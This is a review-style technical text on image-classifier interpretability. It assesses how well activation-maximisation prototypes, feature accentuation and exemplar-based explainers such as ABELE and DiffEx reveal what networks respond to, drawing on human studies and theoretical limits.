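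Participants without reference images could beat chance because the photographs contain clues. Choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gave the right answer 63% of the time, and choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer part of the picture worked equally well. Participants shown prototypes did only about 4 percentage points better than these rules, which ignore the channel.

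Prototypes did as well as photographs here, unlike in the forward-prediction test. One possible reason is that both copies come from the same photograph, so noticing which one broadly resembles the references no longer helps. The test may also be too coarse to detect a difference. A square that covers a dog's eye often covers much of its face too, so knowing that the channel responds only to the eye may not help. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape of the square limit the test's precision. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the response, and for many photographs the difference was small.

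### Do newer prototypes help more?

These studies made their prototypes with the method of *Feature Visualization* or close variants. Newer methods produce clearer pictures, and two groups have tested theirs with versions of the hidden-square task.

*Sparks of Explainability* describes a test of MACO with 174 online participants. The test compared several kinds of visualisation, including the older Fourier method, and had a control group that saw none. Participants' accuracy depended significantly on both the kind of visualisation and the network. But the overall comparison of visualisations included the control group, so the significant effect of visualisation does not by itself show that one method is better than another. The thesis says that single neurons may be the wrong units to test, and proposes repeating the study with meaningful directions in the network's codes.

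Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, a method that matches the features of real images, on nine units inside ResNet50 with 42 participants. Participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. For four class scores, they were right 100% of the time with VITAL and DeepInversion, 93% with MACO and 90% with the Fourier method.

The difference between VITAL and MACO for internal units is small. The reported percentages correspond to 120 and 112 correct answers out of 126. The Fourier method's 87% is much higher than the 67% for prototypes in the 2021 study, which suggests that this study's questions were easier, although the networks and units differed too. Görgün and colleagues do not report results for participants who saw photographs as references or who saw no references. The study therefore supports VITAL over the older methods but does not show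 that VITAL is better than a set of photographs.

In a second study, 58 people rated how well a picture matched the name of its class, and how well a picture of an internal unit matched photographs that strongly activate the unit. VITAL's pictures received far more high ratings than those from the other methods. Participants also described class prototypes in their own words without knowing the class. A text model then scored how similar each description was to the class name, and the median score was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

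The free descriptions are the more demanding test, because the class name could not influence what people saw. Still, a picture that is easy to name does not necessarily help people predict the unit's responses. Comparing pictures of internal units with strongly activating photographs also favours VITAL, because it models its pictures on strongly activating image patches.

High confidence can also be misleading. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to describe features of six transformers and rate their confidence. Average confidence was highest for DINOv2, but DINOv2 scored lowest of the six in a separate task, in which people had to click where a feature would appear in a new photograph.

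### What does forward prediction measure?

Photographs have an advantage as references in the forward-prediction test because the images participants judge are also photographs. Participants can match colours, backgrounds or subjects without identifying the feature that the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues reply that the test should use natural images because explanations are mainly needed for a network's behaviour on them. They add that advocates of prototypes see independence from natural images as a strength, since it supposedly shows more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, prototypes should have helped people predict responses to photographs.

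This reply is convincing if the goal is to predict responses to ordinary photographs, but less so if the goal is to identify what causes those responses. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show birds, with beaks, claws and blue sky as well as feathers. Someone who concludes from them that the unit detects birds will correctly choose a photograph of a bird over one of a car. Someone who learns from a prototype that it detects feathers will make the same choice and get the same score, although only the second person has understood the unit.

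Participants can also choose correctly by elimination, without knowing what the unit detects. If the images with very negative responses all show corn, and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the other must be the right answer. To measure this effect in two of the models from the 2023 study, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's response range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32.

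Scores from the test therefore overstate how well people understand a unit, and by different amounts for different models. In the 2023 study, participants using photographs scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer, but the transformer's score was further above its own baseline. The control used photographs, so it does not show how much elimination contributes when the references are prototypes. But elimination cannot fully explain why photographs do better than prototypes, because they also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image, which left participants nothing to eliminate with.

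In the first experiment, prototypes also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the search once a prototype's activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting pictures had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. With this method, prototypes therefore became readable only when they activated the channels far more strongly than photographs do, which may partly explain why they are a poor guide to how the channels respond to photographs.

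### What could prototypes still be good for?

The averages hide large differences between units. For one channel in the first experiment, four of the ten participants answered correctly with prototypes, but nine did with photographs. For another channel, nine answered correctly with prototypes and four with photographs. Ten answers are too few for a firm conclusion about any one channel, but they suggest that prototypes can sometimes show what a channel responds to more clearly than a varied set of photographs does.

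A fairer test of the main argument for prototypes would use photographs in which features that usually occur together appear separately. For the feather unit, participants could choose between a feather duster and a close-up of a bird's beak. Reference photographs of whole birds would leave them unsure, whereas a prototype showing only feathers should lead them to choose the duster. If prototypes did no better than photographs on this test, that would be strong evidence against the claim that they isolate the causes of a unit's response.

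The newer tasks by Colin and colleagues could also help, because participants point to a feature or describe it and so cannot succeed by eliminating wrong answers. But all 377 participants in their main analysis saw a MACO prototype with nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active, so the results do not show what the prototype contributed. Repeating the study without the prototype would measure this directly.

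Prediction is only one use of a prototype. Borowski and colleagues point out that their test does not measure how helpful the images are for other purposes, such as comparing networks. Researchers may also use prototypes to form hypotheses, as with the arms attached to the dumbbells in Mordvintsev and colleagues' pictures. A prototype can be useful for this even if people cannot predict responses accurately from it alone, as long as researchers test the hypotheses. But people can also form hypotheses from photographs, and none of these experiments compared how many correct ones they form from photographs and from prototypes.

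## When does an artificial prototype misrepresent the network?

A prototype can explain how a network handles natural images only if the network processes both in much the same way. Two images can produce the same "tabby cat" score even if one activates the units that respond to fur, ears and whiskers in photographs and the other activates units that photographs of cats rarely activate. The search depends only on the final score, so it could return either image, but the second would reveal little about how the network recognises cats.

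*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measures how far the two routes differ. It suggests that this difference may explain why people predict a unit's responses less accurately from prototypes than from photographs.

### Comparing paths through the layers

Geirhos and colleagues studied the class scores of Inception V1, because it is clear what each class score should respond to. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten prototypes for each with the method of *Feature Visualization*. They then ran the prototypes through the network, along with photographs of the same classes that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations at 138 layers and sub-layers.

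They compared two images at a given layer using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations. Suppose a layer's four units have activations of 9, 4, 2 and 1 for one cat photograph and 5, 3, 2 and 0 for another. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. Unrelated orders give a correlation of around 0.

Even photographs of different classes have some similarity, so a raw correlation is hard to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled it:

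similarity = (s_prototype − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, s_different is the average between photographs of different classes, and s_prototype is the average between prototypes and photographs of their class. If these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.35, the similarity is 0.25. The similarity is 1 when prototypes resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 when prototypes resemble them only as closely as photographs of other classes do.

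The similarity was close to 0 over roughly the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, the activations for a cat prototype were no more like those for a cat photograph than the activations for an aeroplane or a pizza would be. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, gave the same pattern.

The rise near the end is weak evidence for the prototypes, because the search directly increases a score in the last layer. The middle layers are more informative. A prototype may reasonably differ from a photograph in colour or texture, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that it should at least activate the same detectors for parts of objects.

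Prototypes are unlike the network's training images, and this alone could explain the low similarity. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two photographic baselines with images from ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. ImageNet-V2 is a newer collection with the same classes as ImageNet, and standard models are about 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO's classes do not occur in ImageNet. Photographs of the same class in these datasets still resembled one another much more than prototypes resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, though prototypes may be much further from the training images than NINCO is.

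The test is limited because it compares all the activations in a layer, including those that have no influence on the class score. Photographs of the same class often share a background as well as an object. A prototype that showed only the cause of the response, as advocates of the method intend, would lack that background, so its activations would be less similar to those of the photographs. Weighting each activation by its contribution to the class score would give a more specific test.

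An image can also pass the test and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would follow a natural path, but a viewer might conclude that the unit detects cows. They therefore treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a prototype.

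They conclude that these visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images, which is a broad claim to base on ten classes, one network and one method. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images. They still consider feature visualisation useful for analysing hidden representations, but recommend it for exploring a network rather than confirming a hypothesis, and advise combining it with photographs and other methods.

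### Images that follow a natural path

*Feature Accentuation* describes a similar test of images that start from a photograph instead of noise. The researchers took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and exaggerated each one towards its own class in InceptionV1. They then measured the Pearson correlation between each altered image's activations and those of other photographs of the same class. They excluded the image's starting photograph because that correlation would be high in any case.

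Conventional prototypes again did poorly, but the accentuated images correlated with photographs of the class more strongly than those photographs correlated with one another. The researchers therefore call them "super-natural".

The images could get such a score by exaggerating the features of a class, without looking more natural than photographs. Suppose that a quarter of the variance in each photograph's activations comes from a pattern that the whole class shares, and the rest is specific to the photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.25, but an image whose activations contain only the shared pattern has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them.

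Some of the similarity also comes directly from the method, which penalizes the image for moving away from the photograph in an early layer. When the researchers removed this penalty, the activations became more like those of conventional prototypes, so starting from a photograph was not enough on its own. With a very strong penalty, the images matched well in early layers but less well in later ones, and a moderate penalty gave the best results.

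This is good evidence that optimised images can follow natural paths, but the researchers tested only images exaggerated towards their correct class. The same may not be true when someone exaggerates a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus", or investigates why the network misclassified a photograph.

Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, addresses the same problem by matching the feature distributions of real images across several layers instead of maximising a response. Any method that optimises for natural activations should do better on a path test, so a good result from such a method would be weaker evidence that its explanation is faithful.

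### What a maximum cannot guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what one can infer about a unit from a perfect search. They treat a unit as a function f that maps an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to a response between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with both response values, and uses some rule D to predict the response to every other image.

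One simple rule is always to guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest responses, f_max and f_min. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem states that no rule has a better guarantee. For any rule D and any unit f, there is another unit f′ with the same two images and the same two responses, such that

max |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

where the maximum is over all images x. A second theorem shows that the viewer cannot even be sure whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

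Two units that each look at two pixels illustrate the problem:

A(x) = 0.9 x₁ + 0.1 (1 − x₂)

B(x) = 0.1 x₁ + 0.9 (1 − x₂)

Unit A depends mainly on the first pixel being bright, and unit B mainly on the second being dark. Both give their highest response, 1, when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their lowest, 0, when the colours are reversed. Their prototypes are therefore identical. But if both pixels are white, A responds with 0.9 and B with 0.1, so any single prediction based on their shared prototype must be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

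Knowing more about the unit helps only if the knowledge is very restrictive:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can the viewer predict every response? | Can the viewer tell whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, or to one trained to minimise average error | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, or monotonic (brightening any pixel always moves the response in the same direction) | No | No |
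| It is convex (curves only upwards) | No | No |
| Its response changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

There is no general guarantee that an artificial prototype represents the network accurately. For a convex unit, for instance, the theorem establishes a possible error of only a quarter of the range.

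A limit on how fast the response changes helps because it restricts the response between the two extremes. Suppose a unit takes one pixel as input, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and responds with 0 to black and 1 to white. If its response can never change faster than the brightness, it must equal the brightness everywhere. If it can change twice as fast, its response at half brightness could still be 0 and then rise to 1, or it could already be 1 and stay there.

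Geirhos and colleagues note that networks trained to resist adversarial examples tend to have lower limits of this kind. This fits the earlier finding that people learned more from such a network's prototypes than from an ordinary network's.

Whether a prototype misrepresents a unit also depends on the constraint on the search. If the constraint limits the overall magnitude of the image instead of each pixel, as in the 2009 method of Erhan and colleagues, the prototypes for A and B are proportional to their weights, (0.9, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.9), so the two units can be told apart. But we can recover the weights from the picture only if we know that the unit computes a weighted sum, since a more complicated unit could have the same prototype. We therefore can't guarantee that a prototype represents the network correctly without knowing more about the network than the picture shows.

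These worst-case results show that a misleading unit always exists, but not how often training produces one, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. The error may also occur on an image unlike any photograph. The theorems are therefore compatible with the experiments in which people predicted responses better than chance, especially since those experiments used photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. The argument also applies to photographs that strongly activate a unit, because they too reveal its response at only a few points.

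Some preliminary evidence suggests that simpler units are easier to understand in practice. For 84 units of Inception V1, Geirhos and colleagues started a search from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and accuracy. A second measure, the distance of the whole search path from a straight line, was not significantly related to accuracy.

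### The strongest image and a typical one

An artificial prototype is the result of a search for an extreme example, although the word "prototype" suggests a typical one. Bladon and Bent, for example, searched for images that raised the predicted activity of the fusiform face area above the average for the rest of the cortex. Their brain model, TRIBE v2, predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain.

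| Image | Predicted activity of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The predicted activity for the optimised image was about 4.2 times that for the photograph, or 3.6 times if both are measured relative to the level for noise. Bladon and Bent used only one photograph, so the exact ratio means little. Comparing the optimised image with many photographs of faces would show how far its predicted activity lies outside the normal range.

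The images were still informative about the category. All five searches for the face area produced facial features, such as eyes, noses and the outline of a jaw, although the searches weren't set up to produce faces. A prototype can therefore show what a unit responds to most strongly and still be a poor example of what normally activates it. Zhou and colleagues consider this mismatch between extreme and typical images one of the general biases of activation maximisation.

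The search with the highest predicted activity did not clearly produce the best face. A colour version reached 0.343, almost the same as the greyscale image, but covered the face with a tinted, fine-grained texture.

Bladon and Bent recommend choosing a representative image by looking at several results instead of taking the one with the highest activity. This works when the function is already known, as it is for the face area. When a unit's function is unknown, the choice could favour whatever the researcher expects to see. Their overview of the results includes one image they substituted because it was the clearest face the method had produced.

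A prototype is also limited to what the search space contains. Bladon and Bent made images for MT, a brain region that responds to movement, but searched only still pictures. The resulting images contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, and their predicted activity was the highest of the seven regions in the study. The search could not produce a moving object, which would be a typical stimulus for MT.

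### Moderate responses and combinations of units

Most of a unit's influence comes from images other than those that activate it most strongly. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the activation of each ResNet-50 unit to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed for each image in ImageNet's validation set.

On average, the 100 images that activated a unit most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, though this was more than their 0.2% share of the set. The top tenth of the images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Strong responses mattered more in later layers, where the top tenth accounted for 39% of the effect, compared with 12% in the first layer. The total adds helpful and harmful changes without regard to sign, so it may include many small, unsystematic changes.

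A unit's moderate responses can also have different causes from its strong ones. One unit near the end of ResNet-50 responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but also responded at lower levels to dogs and similar animals. A prototype of snow would correctly show what activates the unit most, but not that it also responds to dogs. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe such a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts, fitted to its whole range of responses.

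Because an artificial prototype shows only what activates an output most strongly, it can hide a fault in the model. In a case from *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), the images that most strongly activated an output did not reveal a bias that the model was known to have learned, but images from the middle of the activation range did. These images came from a dataset, but a computed prototype could miss the bias for the same reason.

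A prototype made by maximising one unit also leaves out how the network combines that unit with others. Suppose one unit responds to dogs and cars, and a second responds only to cars. A later layer can detect dogs by subtracting the second response from the first. The first unit's prototype might show a car, although the later layer uses the unit to find dogs. Zhou and colleagues note that single neurons often represent several concepts. A researcher can maximise a combination of units instead, but has to choose it first, and the search does not show which combinations later layers use.

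### Units that respond to an absence

A unit's response can also depend on what is missing from the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define an "encoded absence" as a case in which adding a concept to an image lowers a unit's response. A network can produce this effect with a negative weight from a detector for the concept, while another source of activity keeps the response high when the concept is absent. Similarly, a standard model of motion detection in fruit flies has a neuron that responds to rightward movement and is suppressed by leftward movement.

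Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to sort images of scattered coloured pixels by whether they contained a green one. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a detector for red and blue and a negative connection to a detector for green. The image patch that activated this output most contained no green, so it did not show that green mattered. The patch that activated it least contained a green pixel.

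They then tested three ImageNet classifiers. For each unit in the last layer before classification, they pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch of another photograph into a random corner of each of the 100 photographs that activated the unit most. The table gives the average response over all units. For the transformer ViT-B/16, it uses the lowest response among the positions in each image.

| Network | Unchanged photograph | With a random patch | With one of the unit's least activating patches |
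|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

A random patch had little effect, so covering a corner does not alone explain the drop. The least activating patches lowered the response significantly more than random ones in all 512 units of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. The size of the drop in the two convolutional networks is more striking than the number of units that qualify, which is unsurprising because the definition counts anything that lowers a response and negative weights are common.

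In ResNet-50, the absence of certain features seemed to help separate similar classes. One channel important for recognising border collies responded to features of that breed, and features of another breed, the Leonberger, suppressed it. Hesse and colleagues chose the patches by hand, so the channels may be less specific than these examples suggest.

Correcting only for the presence of a feature can leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case and no malignant case included a coloured patch. They then applied a standard correction to reduce the classifier's use of the patch as evidence for "benign". The classifier still recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, because it had learned to treat the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant". Correcting for both effects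 raised the 17% to 43%. A prototype for "malignant" would probably contain no patch whether or not the classifier had this bias, so it could not reveal the problem.

Hesse and colleagues propose computing the image that lowers a unit's response the most, in addition to the usual prototype. The search has to use the response before the nonlinear step, because that step would often hide negative values. The extra image can reveal a strong inhibiting feature, as it did for the green pixel, but it is another extreme image. The two-pixel units A and B have the same minimum as well as the same maximum, so the extra image would not distinguish them. Changing one pixel at a time would, because turning only the second pixel of their shared prototype white lowers A's response from 1 to 0.9 and B's from 1 to 0.1.

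## How does this differ from rebuilding images to explain a black-box decision?

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe Mahendran and Vedaldi's task as mainly image reconstruction, not black-box explanation. They add that it produces "a sort of artificial image prototype", which is the source of the term. They use "black box" to mean a model whose reasoning people cannot follow, so an image classifier is a black box even to someone who has all its weights.

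"A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models" defines an explanation as an "interface" between people and a model that is both comprehensible to people and an accurate proxy for the model. A rebuilt image may be easy to look at, but it is not obviously a proxy for the model. Later methods also rebuild images, but specifically to explain a classifier's decisions.

### Four ways to open a black box

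The survey divides the field into four problems. In the table, b is the black box, D is a dataset, and x is a single input.

| Problem | What the method receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | b and D | A simple model, such as a decision tree, that imitates b on all inputs |
| Outcome explanation | b, D and x | The reasons for the decision b(x), from a simple model that imitates b on inputs similar to x |
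| Inspection | b and D | A picture or text that shows how b works, or why it makes some predictions more often than others |
| Transparent design | D only | A new classifier that people can understand without further help |

For the first two problems, Guidotti and colleagues measure success mainly by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the simple model agrees with the black box. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful simple model also copies the black box's mistakes.

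They place inversion under transparent design, among methods that choose representative examples and use them to classify new items. It does not fit there, because it is used to study an existing classifier, not to train one. A later paper by some of the same researchers points out that transparent methods cannot explain a trained black box, because people have to use the transparent model instead.

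Inversion fits better under inspection, where the survey already puts a close relative, Yosinski and colleagues' tools for viewing a network's features. These tools search for images by regularised optimisation, as activation maximisation does. Mahendran and Vedaldi treat activation maximisation and inversion as versions of one search, so it makes little sense to put them under different problems.

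### Correcting the survey's description

The search changes pixels, while the network and the target code stay fixed. The survey incorrectly describes the method as changing "the image representations".

The survey also says that the method uses only information from "the original image representation" and a generic prior. That phrase is correct if it means the original image's code, but a reader could take it to mean the image itself. Mahendran and Vedaldi never give the search the original image, which it could copy.

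The survey describes the aim as understanding which example the network relates to a prediction, which suits a class prototype better than a reconstruction. Mahendran and Vedaldi want to know "what information is preserved by the network output", and they contrast this with methods that trace how the network arrived at the output. They also inverted every layer, and only the last one contains the class scores.

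### How ABELE rebuilds images

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, introduced ABELE, which addresses the outcome problem of explaining why a classifier gave a particular image its label. ABELE needs only the labels the classifier returns for submitted images, so it also works for models without gradients, such as random forests.

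An earlier method of this kind, LIME, hides parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes. The partly hidden images look unlike the images the classifier normally receives. ABELE instead generates complete images that resemble the original.

It does this with an adversarial autoencoder. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns such a list back into an image. A discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's lists from random draws from a distribution chosen in advance, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. After training, the decoder can therefore turn random draws into plausible images. The classifier under study is not used in this training.

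To explain the label of an image x, ABELE then takes these steps:

1. It encodes x as a short code, z.
2. It generates many codes similar to z with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of codes and keeps the most suitable. The final set includes codes whose images get the same label as x and codes whose images get a different one.
3. It discards codes that the discriminator rates below 0.5 and decodes the rest into images.
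4. It asks the black box to label each of these images.
5. It trains a decision tree to predict the labels from the codes.
6. It finds the tree's rule for z, and the closest rules that lead to another label.
7. It generates new codes that satisfy these rules and decodes them. Images that satisfy the rule for z are exemplars, and those that satisfy a rule for another label are counter-exemplars.
8. It compares x with the exemplars, pixel by pixel, to make a saliency map.

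Suppose that the codes have only two numbers, and that a handwritten nine has the code (0.8, −0.3). The tree might contain these rules:

- If the first number is above 0.5 and the second is below 0, the label is nine.
- If the first is above 0.5 and the second is 0 or more, the label is four.
- If the first is 0.5 or less and the second is 0.4 or more, the label is seven.

The code of the nine violates one condition of the rule for four and both conditions of the rule for seven. ABELE therefore uses the rule for four, and its counter-exemplars are fours that resemble this nine. The rules would be hard for a user to interpret directly because the numbers in the code have no names, so ABELE illustrates them with decoded images.

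The saliency map gives each pixel i the value

s_i = median of (x_i − h_i) over all exemplars h

If a pixel has a value of 200 in the original and 190, 210 and 60 in three exemplars, the differences are 10, −10 and 140, and the median is 10. The map therefore shows this pixel as nearly the same in the original and the exemplars. Guidotti and colleagues interpret such areas as having to stay unchanged to keep the label. But the third exemplar's value is very different, so the median can hide evidence that the pixel may change. Pixels can also agree simply because the decoder always draws them the same way, as with the black background of a digit.

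### Whose code is it?

ABELE and inversion both turn a code into an image, but the codes come from different networks. Inversion uses a code from the classifier under study, so if the reconstruction lacks details, the classifier may have discarded them. ABELE uses a code from its autoencoder, so missing details show only a limitation of the tool.

This limitation can hide the real reason for a decision. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a small watermark that appears in many horse photographs. If the autoencoder does not reproduce watermarks, no decoded image will contain one. The tree will then learn how the classifier labels horses without watermarks, and neither the exemplars nor the counter-exemplars can show that the classifier relies on the watermark.

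### Tests on digits, clothes and small photographs

Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they explained the decisions of a random forest and a neural network. The table also gives the autoencoder's reconstruction error (the root-mean-square difference in pixel values) and the instability of the saliency maps for the neural network.

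| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values per image | 784 | 784 | 3,072 |
| Numbers in ABELE's code | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Accuracy of the random forest | 96.9% | 86.5% | 46.1% |
| Accuracy of the neural network | 99.2% | 92.1% | 92.2% |
| Autoencoder error, training images | 39.8 | 27.4 | 20.3 |
| Autoencoder error, new images | 43.6 | 30.2 | 45.1 |
| Instability, ABELE | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
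| Instability, LIME | 1.48 | 1.62 | 1.92 |
| Instability, simple gradient map | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

For CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's error more than doubled on new images. It reduced each photograph to only 16 numbers, so it probably lost much of the information the neural network could have used.

The counter-exemplars for digits were easy to interpret. The neural network still labelled a shape as a nine when it looked much like a four, as long as the upper loop was closed. If the loop had a gap, the label changed to four, and if the lower part was too thin, it changed to seven. Among the clothes, the network labelled a boot with a poorly defined neck as a sneaker. Guidotti and colleagues also decoded a series of codes between the original image's and a counter-exemplar's, so a user could watch the image gradually change until it received the other label.

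ABELE's decision tree imitated the random forests better than LIME's simple model did on all three datasets. For the neural networks, LIME was slightly more faithful on average, but ABELE's results varied less from image to image. This comparison is weak evidence about the original images, because fidelity measures agreement on the images that a method generates around them. A tree can match the classifier perfectly on decoded images that all lack the feature that matters.

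The instability score compares the saliency maps of similar images. It is the largest ratio of the difference between the maps to the difference between the images. ABELE did much better than LIME and about as well as a simple gradient map. But a method that returned the same map for every image would have a perfect score of zero, so stable maps are not necessarily correct.

Guidotti and colleagues could not test the images on people, so they gave them to a simple algorithm that assigns each new image the label of its nearest example. With one to four examples, ABELE's images gave higher accuracy than real images picked by MMD-CRITIC or by a clustering method. With more examples, MMD-CRITIC did better. This test measures how well the examples represent the true classes, not whether they explain the classifier's decision, which may be wrong.

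ABELE is also slow. In tests described in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, it took about 2,000 seconds to produce one explanation for MNIST and 1,800 for CIFAR-10, while LIME took 1 and 10 seconds, respectively.

### Skin lesions and the risk of persuasion

The dependence on the autoencoder was more obvious with medical images. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (Metta, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) adapted ABELE to a classifier that sorts skin lesions into eight types. The classifier's average accuracy per class was 83.8% on the validation images but only 48.8% on the official test set, which may contain other types of lesion.

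An ordinary adversarial autoencoder failed on these images because of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output whatever its input. If every decoded image looks nearly the same, there is nothing to compare. The researchers therefore trained the autoencoder in stages, starting with images of 7 by 7 pixels and adding layers until it could handle 224 by 224. Even then, its error ranged from 0.08 for the most common type of lesion to 0.24 for the rarest (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2021, *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*). ABELE's explanations are thus likely to be least reliable for rare conditions, where a doctor may most need help.

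Metta and colleagues also ran the human test that the original work lacked, with 156 participants. In one task, participants saw a lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars and chose between two diagnoses. They were right 82% of the time, and those with medical training were right 91% of the time. The study had no group without explanations, so it does not show how much the images helped. Participants could also succeed by picking the diagnosis whose examples looked most like the lesion, without learning anything about the classifier.

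In another task, participants rated their confidence in the classifier's diagnosis before and after seeing the explanation. Average confidence rose from 68% to 77%. The researchers had included one wrong diagnosis among the ten, with exemplars and counter-exemplars to match. Initial confidence in this diagnosis was the lowest, at 53%, but it rose the most, by about 22%.

The wrong diagnosis is evidence against treating the general rise in confidence as a benefit, as Metta and colleagues do. A useful explanation should make people less confident when the classifier is mistaken, but here realistic pictures seem to have led participants to accept an error they had begun to doubt. Medical experts did become more cautious afterwards, and their average confidence fell from 78% in the first five questions to 64% in the last four. One wrong case cannot show how often explanations mislead people in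 this way, but it is a reason not to use trust as the measure of a good explanation.

### DiffEx

Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025), in *DiffEx*, address a weakness of ABELE by including the classifier in the generator's training. They combine an encoder with a diffusion model. The encoder's code and the classifier's scores for an image x together guide the diffusion model, which rebuilds the image as x′. Training minimises

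L = L_diffusion + λ · KL( C(x′) ‖ C(x) )

The first term is the usual loss for training a diffusion model. In the second, C gives the classifier's probabilities, and λ sets the term's weight. If the classifier gives both the original and the rebuilt image probabilities of 90% and 10%, the second term is zero. If it gives the rebuilt image 60% and 40% instead, the divergence is about 0.31.

In the watermark example, losing the watermark would change the classifier's output and raise the loss, so training favors keeping it. The second term resembles inversion of the last layer, since both favor an image that produces the same output as the original. But DiffEx's encoder receives the whole original image, so a detailed reconstruction is not evidence that the classifier's output contains those details.

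DiffEx then learns directions in which to move the code, training each one to have a similar effect across images and a different effect from the other directions. It moves a sample of images along each direction and measures the average change in the class probability. It keeps the direction with the largest effect, removes the images whose classification this direction sufficiently explains, and repeats the process with the rest.

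For a classifier that labels faces as male or female, one direction shortened the hair and raised the probability of "male", while another added make-up and raised the probability of "female". Some of the ten directions altered the face without changing the classification, so the ranking step is necessary.

Bourou and colleagues also studied two classifiers that distinguish drug-treated cells from untreated ones. The drug in the first dataset kills cells. Editing images in one direction towards "treated" removed nearly all the cells, another direction removed mainly the cytoplasm, and a third moved the nuclei closer together. The drug in the second dataset scatters a cell structure called the Golgi apparatus, and the edited images showed this. These are known effects of the drugs, so the method found real differences between the groups.

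The differences are real, but the classifier may not use all of them. As with other learned priors, features that occur together in the training images may also change together. If a direction adds both lipstick and earrings and the probability of "female" rises, the combined change matters, but the earrings may contribute nothing.

The rebuilt images got the correct label 95% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. Bourou and colleagues take this as evidence that the images contain no adversarial patterns that could alter the classifier's decision. The test cannot establish this, because the training rewards images that produce the right output, and a faint adversarial pattern could produce it too. A better test would use a second classifier that had no part in the training.

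On faces, DiffEx's edited images were more similar to the originals than those from GCD, an earlier diffusion method, with a structural similarity of 0.67 against 0.55. DiffEx also tended to change one attribute at a time. GCD changed the classifier's output more strongly on faces, but it produced no usable explanation for the cell images.

### The aims compared

Guidotti and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers mostly try to describe how black boxes work, while data-mining researchers are more interested in explaining decisions, even without understanding the details inside. The table shows how this difference affects the methods.

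| | Inversion | Activation maximisation | ABELE | DiffEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What does this code preserve? | What makes this unit respond most? | Why did this image get this label and not another? | Which visible attributes change the classifier's decision? |
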